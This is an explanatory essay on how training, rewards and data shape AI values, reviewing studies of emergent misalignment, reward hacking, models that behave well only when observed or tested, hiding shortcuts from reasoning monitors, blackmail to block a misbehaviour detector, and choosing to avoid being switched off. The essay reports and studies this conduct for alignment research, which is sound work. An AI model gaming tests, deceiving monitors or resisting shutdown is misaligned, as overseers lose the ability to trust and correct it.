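Language models have made the search much easier. In 2023 a team from NVIDIA and several universities introduced Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward function as computer code, then revises the code based on how well a simulated robot learns from it. Its reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. But every task came with a measure of success, such as how fast the robot ran.

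Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, remove the fixed task. Their system starts with three or four reward programs, trains an agent on each, and then scores every agent under every reward. It keeps a reward only if the agent trained on it scores higher under that reward than every other agent, including one that acts at random. One language model uses these results to suggest what kind of reward to try next, and another writes the code.

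Bolouri and colleagues tested this in a card game and three simulated tasks involving balance or movement. By their measure, the final agents' behaviour was 1.8 times as diverse as when they left out the model that plans the search, and 2.5 times as diverse as when a model wrote each reward independently. The agents were also useful for goals that played no part in the search. On ten new card tasks, a controller that switched between 15 of the saved agents did better after 10,000 rounds of practice than agents trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 rounds.

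This makes the search much shorter, because a language model can propose sensible programs, whereas evolution relied on chance mutations. The search took only six generations in the balance and movement tasks and 15 in the card game. But the rule for survival favours what is learnable and distinctive, so if an agent could learn cruelty in one of these worlds, a reward for cruelty would survive as easily as a reward for kindness. Mathewson considers evolved rewards a reasonable but possibly very slow approach, and expects people to remain the final judges of whether the resulting behaviour is good.

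### Whether kindness needs a special reward

The search would be unnecessary if intelligence produced kindness on its own. Millidge suggested in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that empathy might arise this way. A brain learns to predict its own rewards from what it is thinking, and an efficient brain represents similar situations in similar ways. A child's brain probably represents her brother eating chocolate much as it represents her eating it. Once her brain has learned to associate the thought of eating chocolate with reward, it will therefore also respond to the thought of him eating it, and she will feel some pleasure when he does.

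In a reply to that essay, Byrnes agreed that this would happen at first but thought that further learning would remove it. Each time the girl watches her brother eat, her brain predicts a reward that doesn't come. If the predicted reward starts at 0.8 and each disappointment reduces it by a fifth, it falls below 0.09 after ten disappointments. Adults have empathy, so Byrnes concluded that something must protect it from this correction. He later defended that position in *Against empathy-by-default*.

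If Byrnes is right, a developer can't count on empathy surviving in an AI that learns accurately from its rewards. His objection is strongest for a system that keeps learning from rewards of its own. An AI might keep the mistake if it stops learning after a short training period or rarely gets evidence against it.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes tries to work out what protects human empathy. He traces compassion, friendship and spite to inborn drives in the steering part of the brain, but regards this answer as a set of hypotheses that need much more data, especially on how the relevant neurons connect. He complains that hardly anyone else is working on the problem. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may have only a few paragraphs on choosing the reward, with the rest on maximising it. Similarly, neuroscientists study how the brain learns from rewards far more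 than what it finds rewarding.

Byrnes therefore wants reward design to become a research field. If researchers understood how human drives produce compassion, developers could use the same principle and avoid most of the search. They would probably still need some trial and error to set the strength of each drive, since people at either extreme of almost any drive tend to have serious psychological problems, and Byrnes wouldn't know how to calculate the right strength. But he thinks trial and error is useless without the right principle, because if every reward function in the range being searched leads to a dangerous AI, even a perfect search will find a dangerous AI.

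In a thought experiment that he returned to in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes also imagines that an intelligent designer made people. The designer, Ev, lives on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to create humans who will spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm. She makes injuries painful and sugar pleasant, for sensible reasons, and watches some early humans so that she can correct her mistakes. Then she leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

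When Ev comes back, people are avoiding ladders and getting tattoos. They eat ice cream and explore imaginary worlds on a screen. Some take drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them. Although she understood every drive she installed, she couldn't have predicted these results in any detail. Ev represents the developers of an AI, and the 100,000 years represent a period in which AI systems act independently and invent new technology.

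Ev can think ahead, but her creatures still surprise her once they change their surroundings. The story is therefore a reply to the view that the trouble with human evolution was the lack of a designer. It also shows a limit on any search, because testing people on the savannah can't reveal how they will behave in a world with ice cream.

But most of the surprises in the story concern what people eat, wear and do for fun. Parents still love their children and friends still help one another, so by a coarse measure of values, much of Ev's design has lasted. How much this reassures us depends on whether the AI's concern for people is more like the love of children, which lasted, or the taste for sugar, which led people to things Ev never intended.

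### Robustness as a product of selection

Evolution also tested its designs in a great many bodies and surroundings, which may have made human development stable. The biologist Conrad Waddington called this stability canalisation in 1942, and later compared a developing organism to a ball rolling down a valley. After a small push up the side, the ball rolls back to the bottom, but a large enough push sends it over the ridge into another valley. Selection can deepen the valley if organisms that stray from the usual result have fewer offspring.

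As Pope argued, natural selection probably had little chance to make human values more robust to blindness in particular, but protection against common problems might also help with rare ones.

There is some evidence that a mechanism that protects against familiar disturbances can also protect against ones that selection did not prepare it for. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist studied fruit flies with too little of a protein called Hsp90, which helps other proteins keep their proper shape. Some of these flies had deformed eyes, wings or legs, and the kind of deformity depended on the family. The flies had evidently carried hidden genetic differences that a normal supply of Hsp90 kept from doing harm. One general-purpose protein was protecting the flies from many different mutations, although selection is very unlikely to have prepared it for each one. Some biologists think that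 protection against mutations evolved largely as a by-product of protection against everyday stresses such as heat.

In 2002, Mark Siegal and Aviv Bergman found something similar in a computer simulation. They evolved networks of genes that switched one another on and off, and kept only networks whose activity settled into a steady pattern. The networks became less sensitive to mutations, even when the researchers didn't select for any particular pattern.

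So selection may have helped keep blind people's values stable even though blindness is rare. But Hsp90 protects flies because many mutations cause the same problem, misshapen proteins, and nobody has identified anything comparable for human values. The closest candidate so far is the oxytocin receptor in voles, which seems to make bonding more reliable.

Pope could reply that the stability comes from learning itself, so no special safeguard is necessary. On this view, any good learner, including an AI system, finds another way to get a reward when the usual way is blocked.

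This may well be the best explanation of why blindness does so little harm. But it only helps a developer who has the right reward. Learning finds ways around obstacles to whatever is rewarding, so a good learner with the wrong reward will be just as resourceful in pursuing the wrong thing. If this explanation is right, AI systems should tolerate mistakes in their architecture or senses much better than mistakes in their rewards. If the stability came from selection instead, an AI might tolerate neither kind of mistake.

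### Choosing among training runs

AI companies already do some searching. They train several versions of a model, test how each one behaves, and release a version that passes. If a version behaves badly, they change the training and try again. Like natural selection, this process keeps some minds and discards others based on how they behave.

Evolution and AI training differ in what counts as success. A prehistoric mother who only pretended to care for her infants would have raised fewer of them, because selection acted on what happened to the infants. A company's test samples behaviour for a much shorter time, and the AI may be able to recognise it as a test. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) warns that most people who work with simulated evolution have seen it find an unexpected way to score well without doing what they wanted.

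Suppose a company could train 200 versions of a model. Of these, 40 have good values, 20 have bad values but behave well whenever they might be under observation, and 140 misbehave openly. The test passes 95 per cent of the first two kinds and 5 per cent of the third, so the versions that pass are:

| Kind of version | Before the test | After the test | Share after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good values | 40 | 38 | 59% |
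| Bad values, good behaviour under observation | 20 | 19 | 30% |
| Open misbehaviour | 140 | 7 | 11% |

The test has been very useful, raising the share of versions with good values from 20 to 59 per cent, but it has also raised the share of pretenders from 10 to 30 per cent. There are still two good versions for each pretender, and a stricter test of the same kind would not change that.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat an AI's motives as patterns of thought that gain influence when they cause behaviour that training or the developers select. This selection may favour an AI with the values its developers intended, but it may also favour one that wants high scores for their own sake, one that cooperates during training because it wants power after its release, or one with a mix of drives that happens to produce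 highly rated behaviour. When the ratings contain mistakes, some of these AIs can do better than one with the intended values by exploiting them. Since different motives can produce the selected behaviour, the outcome also depends on which motives were likely to arise before any selection took place.

A simple limit shows how much this matters. If a company trains n versions independently and keeps one, and a share p of all versions would be of some kind, then:

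chance that the kept version is of that kind ≤ n × p

If the company chooses among 16 versions, a type of pretender that arises once in 10,000 runs has at most a 0.16 per cent chance of being chosen. Likewise, if only one run in 10,000 produced a kind AI, even a perfect test would almost never find one among the 16. Choosing among finished models therefore can't reliably find good values that are very rare. Either the rest of the training must make such values common, or the search must build on earlier results, as evolution's did.

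Reinforcement learning builds on earlier results in this way, because it strengthens some patterns of behaviour over others at every step. So does a company that keeps adjusting its training until a model passes a test. If the developers find signs of deception, change the training and repeat the same test, they may remove the deception, or they may end up with a model whose deception the test can't detect. They can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the final model. But if a model fails one of these tests and the developers use the result to guide their next attempt, that test becomes part of the search too.

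## What experiments on trained AI systems show

AI developers can train a network, then train it again from the same starting point with one detail changed. No comparable experiment is possible with a child, who can't be raised once with warm parents and again without them.

Researchers can even vary only the random choices in training, such as the order in which a network receives its examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. In 2020 Tom McCoy and colleagues reported training 100 copies of a language model called BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same general-purpose model and differed only in the seed for this last stage of training. They did about equally well on sentences like those in their training data. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", some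 copies were wrong every time, while the best was right in 66 per cent of cases.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found similar differences that year in systems that recognise photographs or read medical scans. They called the cause underspecification, meaning that many different rules fit the training data equally well. The seed helps determine which one a network learns.

An agent can acquire the wrong goal for the same reason. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the far right. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a different goal from the intended one when conditions change. The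 reward was correct in every training level, but agents would have received the same reward whether they were heading for the coin or for the far right.

A preference for walls is very different from a value like kindness. Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments on language models, which can answer moral questions and act on people's behalf.

### The same code for different reasons

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a narrow change in training can have a broad effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved as a helpful assistant, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant provided code with a security hole without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical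 advice. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

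Betley's team also trained models on two other sets of examples. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also stresses this contrast.

The assistant's answers were identical in the two insecure sets, so the difference must come from the requests. A helpful tutor might well give faulty code to a teacher who asked for it, but wouldn't secretly put it in a customer's program. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned the kind of character that would give those answers to those requests, as well as the answers themselves.

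Later work found that the teaching examples could also cause misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, using seven seeds. The models trained on the teaching examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a request about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either version. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, where 0.3 per cent of answers to the classroom version were misaligned.

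Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25 per cent when the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python code. The small amount of ordinary data had almost removed the misalignment on the usual test, but not on prompts that resembled the insecure code.

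### Two seeds and twelve models

When each training recipe is run only once, a chance result can look like an effect of the recipe. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore trained each of 12 openly available models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, using different seeds. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, with 10 for a fully aligned answer, and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if insecure code lowered its score significantly more than secure code did.

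Only two of the 12 models met this standard with both seeds, and three more met it with just one. Llama-3.1-70B, one of those three, lost 2.06 points with one seed and 0.99 with the other, which was too little to rule out chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both seeds, but it lost 3.06 points with one and 4.42 with the other. That difference is larger than the whole effect in Qwen3-235B, the other model that became misaligned with both seeds.

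The two consistently misaligned models were among the largest, each with more than 200 billion adjustable numbers. Larger models and models that started out better aligned generally lost more. This is worrying because developers are most likely to rely on large models that seem well aligned.

The length of training also mattered. With one random seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the insecure coding skill after eight of the 40 training steps, with no detectable loss of alignment. Broad misalignment appeared later. Across all the affected runs, stopping training at the last safe point kept an average of 93 per cent of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that good training practice can avoid emergent misalignment.

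Stopping training early may be less promising than it looks. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that, when given adversarial prompts, a version of Qwen3-235B that had stopped training early behaved much like the fully trained one. The paper also describes trying different learning schedules, but none clearly produced a better aligned model that fitted the training examples equally well. Stopping early may therefore work mainly because the model has not yet fitted those examples so closely.

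### A sentence about cheating

Insecure code is an artificial example, since no company would deliberately train an assistant on it. A more realistic problem is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write one that quits before the tests can run.

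In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat in this way during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In other situations, the models also began cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging safety research. When the researchers changed the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour mostly no longer spread to other situations. Changing the prompt in this way is called inoculation prompting.

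Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and included hints on how to cheat. They then tested it in other settings. In one, it played a trading assistant that could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, it could use blackmail to prevent the installation of a system that would detect misbehaviour.

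In five runs on problems that allowed cheating, the models' overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, clearly higher than the scores of models trained on a version that didn't allow it. When models were also told that passing the tests was the only goal and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, they learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

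Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this idea before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents, such as news articles, that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking and kept doing so when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than before, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs.

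Every one of these four runs scored higher than all five of the earlier runs. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the smaller group:

probability by chance = 1 / 126 ≈ 0.008

So even with so few runs, it is very probable that the documents made things worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that the model had already learned from ordinary text that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too, and that the documents strengthened this link while changing what the model said about it. When they instead tried to create a new link, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, they succeeded.

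Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained several open models on similar tasks and got mixed results. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models reliably learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared in only some models and runs. They found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. A commenter on their report noticed that average misalignment was highest with a prompt that asked the model to cheat, although the uncertainty was large. A single sentence in a prompt can therefore have a large effect in one setting and no clear effect in another.

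A misplaced penalty could also change how a model behaves. Suppose a developer wants to punish shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model can avoid the penalty by leaving its shortcuts out of that reasoning, even if it still takes them. The penalty for lying in Byrnes's example has the same flaw.

Such a mistake needn't make the model's values worse. The model might be no more willing to take shortcuts than before but less open about them, which would make its conduct much harder to judge. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety reporting, thezvi notes that the company avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

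### Models that resemble one another

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked many language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as two government policies, and worked out from the choices how highly each model ranked each outcome. More capable models had more similar rankings, even across different model families. This suggests that models' preferences don't depend heavily on every detail of training, since models from different companies should then have very different preferences.

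Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. In the notation V = f(L, R, E), companies use different versions of L and R, but their E overlaps heavily. The agreement is therefore evidence that some differences between companies have little effect on these preferences. We can't infer from it what would happen with very different text, just as we can't learn the effect of growing up in Germany by comparing two families in Cologne.

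Some of the shared preferences are bad. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If values like these appear by default, low sensitivity to the details of training makes a developer's job harder, because small changes in training would not remove them.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied when in training such views appear. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference training usually follows, in which it learns from pairs of answers ranked by people or other models.

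The researchers fine-tuned four small models on one of two popular datasets and repeatedly asked them about 11 subjects, such as immigration. WildChat contains real conversations with an older chatbot, most of which are neutral. Alpaca contains artificial examples that tend to support whatever the question proposes. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the probability that a Llama model would give a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the same model became 15 percentage points more likely to support immigration. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not intend to teach any view on immigration.

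Preference training on standard data usually changed these views much less, though one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data differed mostly in style, so the data did little to push the models toward different views.

The researchers tested this explanation with 9,453 prompts from the standard datasets. For each prompt, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers then trained the same Llama model to prefer the supporting answers, using three common algorithms. On immigration, PPO left the model's support unchanged, SimPO raised it by 15 points, and DPO raised it by 53. The data and the starting model were the same, so the difference came from L, the learning process. PPO penalises moving far from the starting model, and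 weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

This is an unusually direct test of Pope's claim that values don't depend on delicate settings of the learning process. The models' values did depend on such settings once the data contained a real disagreement about values. With the standard data, their values looked stable mainly because the data put no pressure on them.

Stability in a large commercial model could have the same explanation. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the released models on most safety tests. The released models had also been through reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post suggested that Google might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. OpenAI researchers have reported much larger effects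 from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

### Shaping a character on purpose

A developer would like a model's values to depend strongly on deliberate choices and weakly on everything else. Character training comes close to this on a small scale. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote about ten first-person statements to describe each of 11 characters, such as a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice behind helpful advice. A larger model acted out each character, and three smaller models from different companies learned to prefer its answers to their own. The smaller models then trained on their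 own reflections about the character.

To measure the result, the researchers gave a model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model judged which trait each answer displayed. From 25,000 such answers, the researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before character training to 0.87 afterwards, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was also harder to talk the models out of their new characters than out of characters that came only from an instruction.

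So the description mattered a great deal, and the choice of starting model much less. This helps a developer who knows what to write in the description, but the method also worked for the malicious character, so it works whether or not the goal is good.

Developers can also intervene much earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text), varying only what the text contained about AI. They described thousands of situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one that might bring it an advantage, such as not being switched off. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The added documents depicted situations like those in the main questions, but not like those in the separate set.

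| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical later training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AIs still chose the bad action in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of pretraining therefore lasted. The result also shows that the models' behaviour was highly sensitive to the pretraining text, because changing about 1 per cent of it produced this difference.

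A model that picked at random between two actions would choose the bad one half the time, so the 45 per cent may partly reflect confusion. The error bars come from rewording the questions, not from repeating the training, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip for each model. In one surprising result, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices after the later training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think it may be easier to train away a behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly.

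OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up this work by adding similar documents late in pretraining. According to Jose and Stastny's summary, the benefits often disappeared after further training and didn't extend to more realistic tests.

Early documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then fine-tuned both on identical examples. The models ended up with different values. The effect of one stage of training can therefore depend on an earlier stage. Similarly, in humans, a biological mother's antisocial behaviour predicted an adopted child's callousness only when the adoptive mother gave little praise.

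### Answers, behaviour and values

These experiments measure a model's values only indirectly. Some record stated preferences, or what a model says it would choose or approve of. Others record how a model behaves in a test, such as whether it frames a colleague in a fictional office. Researchers have to infer from these results what the model would do in untested situations.

Models' stated preferences can mislead even without intent to deceive. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly, although its choices reveal such a preference. The model trained on Jose and Stastny's documents expressed approval of reward hacking in almost every way they could think of asking, but this approval didn't have the effect on later training that they expected. Maiya and colleagues judged traits from behaviour because earlier researchers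 had found that models' self-descriptions poorly match people's impressions of them.

Testing a model's behaviour gives better evidence, but the result depends on the test. Dubiński and colleagues' model looked safe until someone asked it to answer in the form of code. A company that compared the model's standard test results with those of an untouched model would have found almost no difference, and might have concluded that training on 90 per cent insecure code does little harm.

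A single score for many kinds of behaviour can also hide differences. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. They found that models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in quite different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability, and that the rates depend on the choice of judge and the thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned.

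A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The commentary on Gemini 4 Argon reports that this model notices tests more often than earlier ones, and quotes written reasoning in which it rejected a deceptive trick because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. A model that avoids deception for this reason might act differently when it doesn't expect its behaviour to be published.

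The same uncertainty applies to bad behaviour. A model that cheats on a badly designed coding test may treat the test as a puzzle where any solution is allowed, and be honest elsewhere. Inoculation prompting depends on this possibility. So a change in how often a model cheats doesn't necessarily mean its values have changed, and two models that cheat equally often may do so for different reasons.

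### Comparing released models

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests of many released models for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

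All of these systems learned from a great deal of human writing, and their developers considered them good enough to release. Such a range would be very surprising if the outcome hardly depended on how companies train their models. Range restriction is less of a problem here than with people, because these systems were trained with the methods that companies actually use.

It is much harder to say which part of the recipe is responsible, partly because companies keep their training data and rewards secret. If two companies' recipes differ in ten details, those details can be combined in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and comparing the two finished models tests only two of them. OpenAI may have cleaned up its scoring systems, trained its models specifically not to cheat, or had a lucky run.

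If the low rates come mostly from deliberate effort, the comparison shows that developers have considerable control over this behaviour, but if they come from an accident of data or random seed, developers could easily lose them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that models often learn to cheat in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not they have done the task. That is plausible, but the cheating rates alone aren't enough to confirm it.

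The Center for AI Safety, where Mazeika works, published a separate comparison called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 75 per cent for Gemini and 78 per cent for Grok. Gray Swan's figure for Opus 5.5 was 4.1 per cent. The rates depend on the tasks, but the two groups broadly agree about which companies' models cheat most, so the differences between companies probably aren't just a quirk of one test.

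Mazeika told IT Brew that simple instructions, such as telling a model to do its own work, can sometimes control the cheating. Where they do, models may differ partly in what they assume the user will allow, and a mistaken assumption is easier to correct than indifference to the user's wishes.

Even a low rate can matter in a system that people use constantly. If a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of tempting situations and each is independent of the others, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 of them is:

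1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models have similar preferences is compatible with this spread. They tested older models, and asked which outcomes the models preferred. Models can agree on that and still behave very differently, just as two people may agree about which charities deserve money but differ greatly in whether they would cheat on an exam.

### Which details matter

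The subject of the bad training examples seems to matter less than what they imply about the assistant. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three versions of a model, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about sport. Each version answered 168 unrelated prompts eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. In experiments with insecure code, changing the training prompts to request the code as teaching material nearly eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, although the code was the same.

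Researchers can partly predict where the misalignment will spread. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares the original model's internal activity on new prompts with its activity on the bad examples. The more similar the activity was, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer to the new prompt tended to be. This was true in all 12 settings the researchers tested, and they could measure the similarity before any fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that the original model's activity partly predicts which questions will get bad answers.

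High sensitivity is less alarming if developers can forecast a dataset's effect before using it, because they can then remove the worst examples or reword the prompts. But these forecasts were for datasets that researchers already knew to be harmful. It may be harder to forecast the effect of a dataset that looks innocent but happens to teach, for example, a view on immigration.

Random seeds seem to matter most when a model is close to a tipping point. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with either seed, while Llama-3.1-70B clearly did so with only one. In an extreme case, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using a prompt meant to stop the character from spreading to other contexts. In nine copies, the character mostly disappeared from ordinary use. But when a new prompt told the copies to be funny while roleplaying, some gave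 their name as Hitler 90 per cent of the time and others never did, so the average would have been a poor guide to any one copy.

### Whether a language model is like a child

Pope's argument depends on AI training resembling human learning in the ways that matter for values. Pretraining on human text exposes a model to much of the culture that children learn from. But by the end of pretraining, the model also has something like the ability to imitate almost any character in literature or on the internet, which a child doesn't have at the start of life. A few thousand examples may then be enough to change which character the model usually produces. This would explain why the wording of a request has such broad effects, and why the models so easily adopt behaviour that no one demonstrated to them.

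People also respond to what an action means. A boy who wrestles with his father isn't learning to attack people, although he makes many of the same movements. But he doesn't usually stop being kind because he spends a term with bad friends. The fine-tuned models look more fragile, even by a coarse measure of values, since some of them went from giving helpful answers to praising Nazis.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because nearly all the fine-tuning data was bad, while a child with bad friends still spends time with his family. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed in 10 per cent ordinary conversation, the models behaved well on the standard questions and misbehaved mainly when something in the prompt resembled the code. This is somewhat like children who behave well at home and badly with certain friends.

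Most of the experiments also change a model that has already formed its habits, which is closer to giving an adult dopamine drugs than to changing the reward circuitry a child is born with. Tice and colleagues intervened from the start of training, but they changed the text, which belongs to E. Their results therefore fit the view that culture supplies much of the content of values, at least for systems that learn by imitating text, but provide little evidence about which rewards a system needs.

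Signer's objection was about rewards, and Langosco's game-playing agents are closer to what Signer had in mind. They learned almost everything from reward, with no human writing from which to infer what the designers wanted, and many learned to run to the wall. Companies now use far more reinforcement learning on language models than they did in 2022, when Pope and Signer had their exchange. A more direct test would be to train several models on the same text, give each a different set of social rewards from the start, and repeat each run with several random seeds. Researchers could then see how much the rewards change the way the models treat people in situations unlike any in training.
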